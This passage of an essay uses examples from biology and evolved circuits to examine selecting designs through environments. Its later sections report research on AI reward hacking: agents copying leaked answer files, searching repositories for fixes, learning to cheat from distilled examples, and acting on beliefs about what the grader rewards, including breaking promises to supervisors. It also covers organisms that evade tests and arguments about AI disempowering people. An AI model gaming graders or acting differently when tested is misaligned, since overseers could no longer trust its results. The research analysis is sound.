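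*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports an experiment, begun in 1982, that housed each family of hens together in one cage and kept or rejected whole families rather than individual hens. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days a year, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. The hens also laid more often while alive (0.68 eggs a day instead of 0.52), but longer lives explain most of the gain, since 348 days at the old rate would have produced about 181 eggs.

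In this experiment, Muir compared the selected families with an unselected line, not with a line bred from the best individual layers. The experiment therefore didn't test group selection against individual selection, although people sometimes cite it as if it did, and the high mortality at the start was not a result of individual selection within it. The unselected hens also lived alone, so we can't tell from their record how much of the improvement in shared cages came from changes in housing or care. Survival improved faster than Muir expected, with most of the change complete by the third generation.

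The breeders did not have to score aggression to reduce it. However, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996) describes the hens as selected for survival as well as egg production. Selecting on each cage's egg count alone would also have penalised pecking, because hens that are pecked to death stop laying.

A hen that lives alone is never tested on how she treats other hens. A shared cage tests this, but a breeder who records each hen's eggs separately doesn't count a hen's effect on her cagemates' laying. An environment can therefore contain the consequences of a fault without selecting against it, because the harm falls on others. Something similar happens when a factory pollutes a river without paying for the damage.

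Plants can show the same pattern. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes an experiment in which Goodnight tried to change the leaf area of *Arabidopsis*, a small relative of cabbage. Leaf area responded when he selected groups of plants but not when he selected individuals.

Muir could impose the conditions that make group selection work. *MULTILEVEL SELECTION WITH KIN AND NON-KIN GROUPS, EXPERIMENTAL RESULTS WITH JAPANESE QUAIL* lists them as small groups of close relatives, little movement between groups, and the complete removal of groups that fail. Most biologists think these conditions are rare in nature. A designer who copies natural selection without creating these conditions should expect designs that do well at their neighbours' expense.

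### Bacteria that live on one sugar

A trait can also disappear even if keeping it does no harm. The best evidence comes from an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each population into a fresh flask in which glucose is the only sugar. The bacteria double between six and seven times a day, and after 20,000 generations they were about 70% fitter on glucose than their ancestors. They did not need the ability to live on other foods in the flasks.

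Biologists have disagreed about why that ability declined. One explanation is that mutations that help the bacteria grow on glucose impair their other abilities. The other is that mutations that damage unused abilities don't affect how well the bacteria grow in the flask, so selection doesn't remove them and they slowly accumulate.

Cooper and Lenski had earlier found evidence for the trade-off. They measured respiration on 95 foods and found that many of the same abilities had declined in separate populations. Random damage shouldn't produce such similar declines so soon.

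In *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, Leiby and Marx (2014) repeated the respiration test and found, strangely, that the bacteria appeared to have become worse at using glucose itself. The test was evidently a poor measure of success, so they measured how fast the bacteria grew instead. By then, six of the twelve populations had evolved much higher mutation rates, up to about 100 times normal, because of faults in DNA repair. The table counts the combinations of strain and food in which growth had changed, and its last row is the difference between the two rows above it.

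| Strains | Generation | Faster growth | Slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20,000 | 165 | 99 |
| All | 50,000 | 119 | 167 |
| Normal mutation rate | 50,000 | 80 | 52 |
| High mutation rate | 50,000 | 39 | 115 |

The gains are surprising because Leiby and Marx mostly chose foods on which the earlier study had found losses. Strains with normal mutation rates were still better off on balance after 50,000 generations on glucose. The losses were concentrated in strains with high mutation rates, as we would expect if accumulated damage was the main cause.

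Leiby and Marx also grew the bacteria at 30°C instead of the usual 37°C, because many random mutations make proteins unstable and cooler conditions can partly compensate. Strains with high mutation rates did better relative to their ancestors at 30°C in 98 cases and worse in 37 cases. The other strains split almost evenly, 56 to 57.

Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, accepts that the respiration test was unreliable and that there were fewer trade-offs than the earlier study suggested, but concludes that both processes shaped the bacteria. Some trade-offs are clear. All twelve populations lost the ability to use the sugar ribose within 2,000 generations. Mutants that lack this ability are 1 to 2% fitter on glucose, and they arise unusually often, about 5 per 100,000 cells per generation. At that rate, mutation alone would have removed the ability from only about a tenth of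 the cells in 2,000 generations. With a 1.5% advantage, mutants can grow from one cell in 20,000 to half the population in roughly 1,000 generations.

Other trade-offs have proved hard to escape. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* examines two strains that live side by side in one of Lenski's populations. One grows faster on glucose and excretes acetate, while the other switches to acetate more quickly. After thousands of generations, neither strain does both well. But Maddamsetti (2022), in *Idiosyncratic Purifying Selection on Metabolic Enzymes in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, found that selection preserved different enzymes in different populations, so it is hard to predict which abilities will last, even in identical flasks.

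The cause affects how often the designer of an environment must test a trait to keep it. Suppose losing an ability gives a 1.5% advantage most of the time and a 50% disadvantage when the ability is needed. On a simple average, the ability should last if the environment demands it more than about 3% of the time. If losing it gives no advantage, much rarer demands are enough, because they only have to remove damaged copies faster than mutation produces them. A few kitchens with frosted pastries might therefore be enough to keep a toaster's fire protection, if households reliably discard the toasters that fail there.

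### Features nobody meant to include

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex describes evolving a circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulation. The chip was a grid of simple cells that a computer could rewire, and the circuit could use a 10-by-10 block of them. It had to produce a high voltage for one of two tones, 1 and 10 kilohertz, and a low voltage for the other. It had no clock to time the signals, though an engineer would normally consider one essential.

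After several thousand generations, the circuit distinguished the tones almost perfectly. Thompson then held individual cells at a fixed value to see which ones mattered. A few cells had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. They presumably influenced the rest through some physical effect, such as electromagnetic coupling, that digital designers try to suppress. The circuit also did worse when Thompson loaded it into a different part of the same chip.

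Thompson's score correctly measured whether the circuit could tell the tones apart. But every candidate ran in the same corner of the same chip, and an environment can't select for tolerance of something that never varies in it. Thompson later tested each candidate on several chips under different conditions, which favoured circuits that didn't depend on the peculiarities of one chip.

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002) describes a more striking dependence. They wanted a circuit that generated a regular oscillation. One evolved circuit instead worked as a radio, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up the oscillations of nearby computers, which it then amplified. Nobody had meant to supply that signal, and the score didn't distinguish between generating an oscillation and receiving one. In a room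 without a computer, the circuit would presumably have had nothing to amplify.

A simulation contains only what somebody programmed, which makes it seem safer, but that includes the programmers' mistakes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes by Lehman and colleagues, describes simulated swimming creatures that Karl Sims evolved in the 1990s. Some of them twitched small body parts so rapidly that errors built up in the calculation of their movement and pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. In another case, Robert Feldt evolved a system for braking aircraft as they landed. Some solutions received perfect scores for gentleness because they applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero.

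The case in that collection most relevant to Chvykov's proposal involves digital organisms, programs that copy themselves and compete without a written score. Charles Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system tested the mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent did, but the organisms kept getting faster.

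Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Mutants that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs passed the test, then reproduced quickly in the main environment. Lehman and colleagues describe this as "playing dead". Nobody had intended the inputs to distinguish the two environments, but selection favoured programs that used them that way.

Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs like those in the main one. This helped, but some organisms used the random numbers to decide whether to perform the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and, if it passed, still gained some speed. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test and instead tracking how fast organisms reproduced in the main environment, removing any that became faster than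 their ancestors.

### The coin at the end of the level

Even a correct objective in a simulator without bugs can select the wrong behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward only for reaching the coin, which was what the researchers wanted, but in every training level the coin was at the far right.

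When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, though it could still jump over the obstacles and avoid the monsters. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

Going to the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward in every training level, so the agent learned whichever was easier for its network to pick up. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. An agent that always ran to the end now earned slightly less reward, so training could favour going to the coin.

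This problem affects any design kept because it succeeded in one environment. Chvykov's condition requires every design that lasts to be acceptable, but a design can be acceptable only in the environment that selected it. For example, if every kitchen in the trial has a smoke alarm, households may keep toasters that would be dangerous in homes without an alarm.

### Is human evolution an example?

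Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that training a system hard on an exact objective doesn't make it pursue that objective when its surroundings change. His example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that increased *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is roughly an organism's success in spreading its genes, including the copies in its relatives. Yet very few people try to maximise it. In our ancestors' surroundings, a desire for sex reliably led to children, and people kept that desire after contraception broke the connection.

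Critics of this argument reply that fitness is a measure of selection, not its target. For example, a breeder who likes pale moths might start with 100 moths, in which 60% of the copies of a colour gene are the pale version. She breeds from all 36 pale moths, three quarters of the 48 intermediate ones and half of the 16 dark ones. If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, every original pale copy leaves 45 copies on average and every dark copy leaves 32.5. The pale version therefore has higher fitness, and the fitness figures measure how strongly she selected for paleness. It would be odd to say that she was selecting for fitness.

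The traits that selection favours also change in nature. Soot made dark moths harder for birds to see in industrial England, and cleaner air later gave the advantage back to pale ones. The critics therefore think we should compare people's motives with the particular traits that selection favoured, such as wanting sex and wanting to care for children. Most people still have those motives. In one 2022 survey, only 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted them.

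People limited their families before modern contraception appeared. Among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, anthropologists recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. On this view, people have always weighed children against other things, and evolution is weak evidence that selected motives persist. A system trained on one constant criterion might keep to it even better than people keep to theirs.

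Defenders of the analogy point out that birds, unlike the breeder, have no preference for a colour. Selection favoured dark moths because they survived and reproduced better. Defenders also agree that people have kept their old motives, and they see this as the problem. A motive that spread because of its effects in one environment can persist when those effects disappear. Some motives, such as curiosity and the fear of death, don't prescribe particular actions, so in new surroundings they can lead to behaviour that never occurred before, including welcome behaviour such as the eradication of smallpox.

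Both sides can accept that selection in one environment produces motives that worked there. They disagree about how far behaviour will depart from the original purpose in a new environment, and we can't infer from the history of a single species how often large departures occur.

The critics' reply may reassure someone who trains a system on a fixed and correct objective, but it is less reassuring for someone who relies on an environment alone. If fitness isn't a target, nothing in the process represents the designer's purpose. The environment selects whatever traits work there, and the designer has to hope that they serve her purpose elsewhere too.

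### Common shocks and rare ones

An environment can test a trait too rarely. *Mutation, Specialization, and Hypersensitivity in Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2002), by Zhou, Carlson and Doyle, models each organism as a grid of occupied and empty cells. A disturbance hits one cell. If that cell is occupied, the organism loses it and every occupied cell connected to it, much as a fire burns an unbroken stretch of forest. Organisms that keep more occupied cells are fitter. Empty cells work as firebreaks, but they don't count towards fitness.

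Disturbances hit some parts of the grid far more often than others. Mutation and selection produce organisms with many firebreaks in those parts and large unbroken areas elsewhere. Common disturbances then do little damage, but a rare one can destroy much of the organism. This combination of robustness and fragility is called *highly optimised tolerance*.

A simpler calculation shows why selection produces it. Suppose an organism has 10 units of protection to divide between two kinds of shock, and the loss from a shock is 1 divided by the protection against it. Of every 100 shocks, 99 are of the common kind and 1 is of the rare kind. The average loss is lowest when protection is proportional to the square root of each shock's frequency:

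| Division of protection | Loss from a common shock | Loss from a rare shock | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units against each | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 9.1 against common, 0.9 against rare | 0.11 | 1.10 | 0.12 |

Selection for a low average loss favours the second organism, even though a rare shock harms it more than five times as much as it harms the first. Omitting a condition entirely is the extreme case of testing it too rarely. If the shock never occurred during selection, the best organism would have no protection against it.

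Researchers have looked for this pattern in living things. *Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence* models the ageing immune system, in which memory cells that match past infections replace cells that could respond to new ones. The system becomes better at handling common infections and worse at rare ones. As in the dispute over Lenski's bacteria, this could come from specialisation or accumulated damage, but in the model specialisation alone is enough to cause it. *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms* (Nayak, Salim and colleagues, 2008) analyses three models of how cells control their division and finds that fragile mechanisms in those models are targets of drugs in cancer trials.

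These are models that assume limited resources for protection. When one safeguard protects against both common and rare shocks, a design can become more robust to both. A fuse, for instance, cuts the current no matter what caused the overload.

### Comparing the two kinds of omission

Forgetting a criterion when choosing the kitchens can do as much harm as forgetting it when writing the score, since the theorem on omitted attributes can apply to both. But a designer who writes a score must still choose an environment in which to measure it. The evolved circuit, the radio and the coin-collecting agent all had written scores, so their designers could leave gaps in both the formula and the environment. A designer who drops the formula removes one source of omissions, but she can no longer demand anything that the environment would never test.

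Omissions from an environment are harder to find by inspection than omissions from a formula. An engineer can read a formula with three terms and ask a colleague what is missing, but nobody has a list of what a kitchen tests. Thompson had to interfere with his circuit's cells one at a time to discover which ones it depended on, and Ofria noticed the fixed inputs only after his organisms had evolved to exploit them. Faults in the environments that companies use to train language models can be similarly hard to spot.

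However, an environment may be easier to repair than a formula, because someone has to name a missing criterion before adding it to a formula. Testing circuits on several chips exposes them to every difference between those chips, including ones that no engineer could name. This seems to be the strongest argument for relying on an environment, provided the environment is varied.

Somebody still chooses what varies in the environment. A thousand American kitchens differ in their crumbs, pets and children, but they all supply about 120 volts. A toaster bred in them could fail as soon as somebody plugs it into a German socket, which supplies 230 volts. The firm could find this out cheaply by trying its surviving designs in a few foreign kitchens that played no part in the selection, much as Thompson moved his circuit to another part of the chip. Such a trial will reveal that a design depends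 on some condition only if that condition is different in the new kitchens.

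## Do the environments built to train today's AI move the problem?

Companies that train language models now use something much like the thousand kitchens. They give a model a task, some tools and a *sandbox*, an environment that its builders try to isolate from the outside world so that failures do no harm. The model can attempt the task in any way, and a grader checks the result. Training then makes whatever led to success more likely, so nobody has to write down how to find a bug or search a log file.

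People still write a great deal, but most of it now concerns the environment where the model trains. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains how this works in software. A builder takes a public project and restores the code to how it was just before somebody fixed a bug. The description of the bug becomes the task, and the grader is a set of hidden tests that the old code fails and the real fix passes. No person has to judge each attempt, so a company can run enormous numbers of them.

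### How success shapes a model

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, use a common training method that compares several attempts at the same task. Attempt i receives a reward rᵢ, and its *advantage* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes the steps in an attempt more likely if the attempt has a positive advantage and less likely if it has a negative one. Suppose a model tries a task eight times, earning 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, and two attempts pass. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Both successes get +1.73 even if one came from fixing the bug and the other from copying an answer that somebody forgot to delete.

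When all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Builders therefore look for tasks that the model solves some of the time. A pass-or-fail reward with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time but only about 0.01 when it succeeds once in a hundred tries. Gui picked tasks by how much the reward varied between attempts.

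This choice already leaves some criteria out. Tasks with hidden tests are usually ones that somebody has already finished and a machine can check, so an agent trained only on them gets no practice at turning down a bad request. Pass-or-fail grading also gives an honest report of failure the same zero as a false claim of success.

The tests leave out more criteria, as METR found when maintainers rejected about half of the changes that had passed. The sandbox can also omit a criterion, because it may not contain the things an agent could damage. For example, an agent can't learn to spare another team's files in a sandbox that holds only one project. A sandbox may also contain something the real job would not, such as the answer to the task.

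### Answers left in the sandbox

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often agents exploit such leaks. It gave 13 models multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data and training a predictive model on it, or tracing a fault through a large set of logs. Every task had an honest solution, but the sandboxes followed common practice in public benchmarks and so also offered shortcuts, including answer files the agent could reach and grading programs it could edit. Thaman recorded separately whether the answer was right and whether the agent had used a shortcut.

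One task required an agent to pick out certain entries from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 instead found a file of precomputed answers and copied from it in two steps. The result was correct, so a grader that checked only outcomes would have rewarded it. When Thaman made the file inaccessible, o3 picked out the entries from the log itself.

Reinforcement learning may make shortcuts more common. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and the same initial training on text, but V3's later training relied mainly on examples to imitate, while R1-Zero's consisted of reinforcement learning. V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The gap was 11.7 to 15.1 percentage points in each of the four kinds of job.

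As Thaman acknowledges, this comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning, because the rest of the two models' later training also differed. V3 may have learned from good examples to avoid shortcuts that R1-Zero never learned to avoid. Thaman adds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models also cheated more when they had more reinforcement learning. The gap is large at OpenAI (0.9% for GPT-4o and 11.8% for o3), but at Anthropic the pattern depends on counting Claude 3.7 Sonnet as more of a reinforcement-learning model than the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is debatable.

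Thaman then hardened the sandboxes by restricting which files agents could read, protecting the grader, checking each step and randomising intermediate results. Shortcuts fell from 6.5% of cases to 0.8%, while the share of correct answers hardly changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). No single measure reduced shortcuts by more than 41.5%, so the builders needed to combine several.

That large improvement for little effort makes hardening an obvious first step. But the people who harden a sandbox work from shortcuts that somebody has already seen, so they are writing a list again, this time of things an agent must be unable to do. Thaman's detector has the same limitation because it recognises six known categories of exploit, so the true rates could be higher.

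Harder work also brought shortcuts back. Thaman made the honest solutions more laborious, with larger inputs, decoys and tighter limits on time, and left the available shortcuts unchanged:

| Model | Shortcuts on standard jobs | Shortcuts on harder jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
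| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for all 13 models, though the increases for the two Claude models are small enough to be chance. This is a problem for anyone building a training environment, because the tasks that teach a model most are those at the edge of its ability, where it also has the most to gain from a shortcut.

### Did leaky environments teach models to look for answers?

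Public software projects are especially prone to leaks because they store their own history. If a builder rewinds a project carelessly, the later fix stays in the files, where an agent can find it. Gui removed the later history, blocked internet access and made the files read-only. Nine models then made three attempts each at 20 difficult tasks from the large open-source projects Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM.

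Nearly every model went looking for the answer anyway. Models typically started by working honestly, but when they got stuck, they searched the project's history, then its internal storage, and finally the rest of the computer. They did this on all but two of the 20 tasks, and those two were among the easier ones. Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. Gui flagged its searches on only one task, where they were probably ordinary engineering.

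Gui concludes that the models learned this habit in earlier training environments that leaked the answer. The models' behaviour fits that explanation: they tended to search in similar ways, and one remarked that benchmark makers often copy a project at an earlier point and may leave the fix inside. But Gui didn't train any models, so the experiment can't show where the habit came from. A model could also have read about leaky benchmarks, or learned the habit from programmers, who should check whether somebody has already fixed a bug before working on it. Searching for a fix is cheating only because the people who set the task wanted the model to work out the answer itself.

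Khalifa and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic puzzles. Each model had to combine some numbers to reach a target, and it could edit both the puzzle and the program that checked the solution. It earned a reward whenever the check passed. A hidden score recorded whether it had solved the original puzzle.

A loophole alone usually did not lead models to cheat. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, six never learned to cheat and got better at the puzzles instead. The researchers then gave those six preliminary training on about 15,600 worked examples written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every example that passed the check, including the roughly 1.2% (fewer than 200) in which o4-mini had cheated. After this training, several of the six learned to cheat during the same reinforcement learning. Two ended up cheating more than 96% of the time, while Llama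 3.1 8B still hardly cheated at all.

Part of the reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen things a model sometimes does. The examples taught the models to cheat, and the reward then strengthened the habit. This supports Gui's general idea that earlier training introduces the habit, but these models acquired it differently, by copying another model's work. The researchers' filter let the cheating examples through because it tested only whether the check passed and had no criterion for how it was passed.

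In a second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that showed cheating. One small model's cheating rate levelled off at about 19% when 5% of the examples showed cheating, and reached roughly half when 10% or 20% did. A builder who can't find every bad example still gains something by removing most of them.

### Tests that ask for too much

An environment can also impose criteria that nobody wanted. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark with 731 public tasks. The best models' pass rate on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher reviewed them and judged 200 broken, while experienced software engineers, five to each task, judged 249 of them broken. OpenAI estimates overall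 that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

Some tests were too loose and let incomplete fixes pass. Others were too strict and rejected correct solutions, for example by requiring a function name that the task description never mentioned. Some descriptions omitted a requirement that the hidden tests enforced, and a few pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. OpenAI attributes much of this to the fact that programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change to a project, not to judge every possible solution.

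This kind of fault is the reverse of an omitted criterion, but both can occur in the same test. A test that rejects code because a function has the wrong name may still ignore whether anybody can read the code.

Models evidently pass some of these faulty tasks. If the engineers are right, 65.9% of the benchmark's tasks are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must have passed faulty tasks that make up at least 14.4% of the benchmark. The engineers named loose tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Even a model that passed every one of those must also have passed tasks with other main faults, which make up at least 5% of the benchmark. It may have done so by following the project's usual conventions, remembering the published solution or guessing what the hidden tests would check.

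Such faults distort scores in a benchmark. Gui notes that builders use the same format of projects and tests for training, where the faults would also change what the model learns. If the description leaves out something the grader checks for, a model does better when its reasoning covers the grader as well as the request.

OpenAI withdrew its earlier advice to use SWE-Bench Pro. It also notes that such faults are now easier to find, because AI agents can inspect tasks in far more depth than was practical for people. However, the engineers were about twice as likely as the agent-assisted review to name loose tests as a task's main fault. Loose tests leave something out, so the agent-assisted review was weakest at finding omissions.

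### Letting a search choose the environments

People who worry that an environment lacks something important can make it more varied, but they have to think of the right variations. *Unsupervised environment design* automates this step with a second search. The designer supplies a simulator with adjustable settings, such as the positions of a maze's walls, and a program searches for the settings from which the system can learn the most. Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, introduced the term in 2020.

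A program that looked for the settings with the lowest scores would just produce impossible mazes. Dennis and colleagues therefore had it look for high *regret*, the difference between the best score anyone could get in an environment and the score the system actually gets:

regret(d, E) = best possible score in E − score of d in E

Here d is the design and E the environment. Training aims for *minimax regret*, which means finding the design whose largest regret in any environment is as small as possible. Suppose a firm scores an American toaster by the percentage of slices it browns well in three simulated kitchens:

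| Kitchen | This toaster | Best possible | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, 120 volts | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| German, 230 volts | 10 | 95 | 85 |
| No electricity | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Searching for the lowest score would select the kitchen without electricity, where no electric toaster can improve, while searching for the highest regret selects the German kitchen. Calculating regret requires the best possible score, which nobody knows in practice, so Dennis and colleagues trained a second agent and used its lead over the first to estimate regret.

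The method handles conditions that are rare or missing in ordinary training well. The agent that ran past the coin, the standard example of goal misgeneralisation, has no regret in levels where the coin is at the far right and high regret where it is elsewhere. A search for high-regret levels would therefore keep moving the coin, without the designer having to suspect that its position mattered.

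This protection can raise the average loss. Take the earlier organism that divides 10 units of protection between common and rare shocks. If it put all 10 units against one kind, its loss from that kind would be 0.1. An even split loses 0.2 from each, so its regret is 0.1 for both, which makes it the minimax choice. But its average loss is 0.20, while the lowest possible average is 0.12. A firm that sells millions of toasters might reasonably prefer the lower average, unless the rare shock is as serious as a house fire.

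Somebody must still specify the settings, the simulator and the score. If the simulator has no setting for what people toast, the search will never test a frosted pastry. Language models can now write new environments, which loosens this restriction, but every new task still needs a grader. The score is the bigger difficulty, because regret depends entirely on it. If the firm scores only browning, a kitchen in which the toaster browns the bread perfectly and sets fire to the curtains has a regret of zero. The score then won't lead the search back to that kitchen or cause training to change the toaster.

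### Models that think about the grader

More variety also changes which habits are worth learning. The quirks of one environment are of little use in the next, but working out what the grader rewards helps in almost all of them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it thinks about its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

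Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, stresses that reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. The boat that circled in the lagoon was hacking its reward, but it had no concept of a grader, so it wasn't reward-seeking. A model that doesn't tamper with the tests because it expects to be caught is reward-seeking without hacking anything, and it behaves well for as long as it believes there is a competent grader.

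Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that acts to please the grader usually behaves the same way as one that acts to do what its developers intend. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing the models' beliefs. They took versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, which included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. They did not state the preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or treat them as a test.

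Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version usually kept its promises when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, but during training its honesty had come to depend more on that belief. The researchers found a similar but uneven trend across 14 coding tests, in which the invented documents concerned harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, with no grader involved, the models' responses changed little over the run. So the models had become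 more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to any authority they read about.

These results come from one training run of an older model and may not hold for others. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find the effect. One negative result on a different model, from a course project, doesn't overturn the finding about o3. But it counts against Meinke's view that today's models are "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, at least if that view covers every model trained with automatic graders.

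### Why variety may not help

Moving the coin works because it makes the two goals earn different rewards. But no training environment can give a reward-seeking model less reward than a well-intentioned one if the reward-seeking model correctly predicts its grader. The two score equally when the grader rewards what the developers want, and the reward-seeking model scores higher when the grader is wrong. Højmark and colleagues conclude that simply widening the range of training tasks may not remove reward-seeking. A search for regret wouldn't detect it either, because a model that always earns the highest available reward has no regret in any environment.

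A less skilful model will sometimes misjudge the grader and lose reward. Training could then push it towards doing the task straightforwardly, but it could equally teach the model to judge the grader more accurately.

More varied training might even encourage reward-seeking. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), from Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical account of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. This account, called *Trait Selection Decomposition*, predicts that if the total amount of computation stays the same, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

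Suppose a company has enough computation for 10,000 training attempts, divided equally among its environments. The model gets 1,000 attempts to learn the particular skills each environment needs if there are 10 environments, but only 10 attempts if there are 1,000. In both cases, it can get up to 10,000 attempts' practice at trying to work out what the grader will check, provided that what it learns about graders in one environment carries over to the next.

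*Physics of RL* explores this in a simplified model. An attempt either involves reasoning about reward, with probability p, or relies on skills specific to the environment, so that

expected reward = p × (reward when thinking about the grader) + (1 − p) × (reward otherwise)

If thinking about the grader earns more reward at first, training raises p. But training also improves the specific skills, and in a single environment these may catch up before p has risen far. When the habit transfers between environments and the specific skills don't, adding environments speeds up the rise in p but not the improvement in those skills. In the simplified model, enough variety then makes the habit dominate, however rare it was at the start. Variety needn't favour the habit if thinking about the grader gives no advantage, or if the specific skills transfer just as well.

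Like reward-seeking, reading the instructions carefully and trying to give the user what she wants work in every environment. Variety favours all three, so the outcome depends on how often graders reward something other than what the user wants. Each test that requires an unstated detail, or accepts a copied answer, gives a model that thinks about the grader a small advantage over one that thinks about the user. Repairing graders may therefore matter more than adding environments.

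The breadth of training can benefit people when the environments reward the right things. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios aimed at beneficial traits improved models' results on dozens of benchmarks of good behaviour, including in areas the training hadn't covered. The improvement persisted when testers pressured the models to misbehave. This is encouraging because nobody had to list every situation in which the model should behave well. But those benchmarks also use graders, and a model could improve its results by getting better at guessing what graders reward. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving the model false beliefs about its grader before and after this training, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

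## Can selection screen out failures that cannot be undone?

In most of the earlier examples, a fault did some harm before anyone or anything acted against it. Hens pecked their neighbours to death before Muir stopped breeding from their families, and agents ran past the coin before training could correct them. In *Designing environments to select designs*, Chvykov imagined somebody forgetting the criterion that a machine must not kill everyone while it improves a toaster. Selection couldn't correct that fault after it happened, because nobody would be left to run a second round.

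The argument that selection can't remove such a failure has four premises:

- Selection removes a fault only after some candidates have shown it.
- This failure ends the trials for every candidate.
- No milder fault reliably accompanies it.
- There is nowhere that candidates could commit it harmlessly.

If all four are true, the conclusion follows, so people who trust selection have to reject at least one of them.

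### A failure that everyone shares

Selection compares outcomes, so a fault that has never affected an outcome can't count against a design unless it is linked to something that has. Selection can still work against irreversible failures. Natural selection, for example, depends on death, which is irreversible, and it works because other organisms survive.

Suppose 10 of a firm's 1,000 toasters have a fault that gives each a 50% chance each year of starting a fire. If a fire destroys only the kitchen it starts in, about half of the faulty toasters are gone after one year, and there is a 92% chance that none is left after seven. Now suppose that a single fire would destroy all thousand kitchens and the firm. The firm then has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving the first year. If it does survive, it does so by luck, and selection has removed none of the ten faulty toasters.

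Chvykov's condition, that every lasting design must be acceptable, is especially hard to meet for failures that cannot be undone. Households can throw away a dangerous toaster, but a machine that killed everyone who could switch it off might last a very long time.

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that people must get a sufficiently powerful AI system right on the "first critical try", because a failure at that level would kill everyone and so end the trials. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that there is a first critical try and sees a good chance that AI systems could abruptly disempower people. But he thinks a single failure is very unlikely to lead to rapid doom as Yudkowsky describes, because he expects weaker systems to have caused serious harm or greatly advanced research by then. They disagree mostly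 about what happens before the critical try, which affects whether milder faults give a warning.

### What a clean record shows

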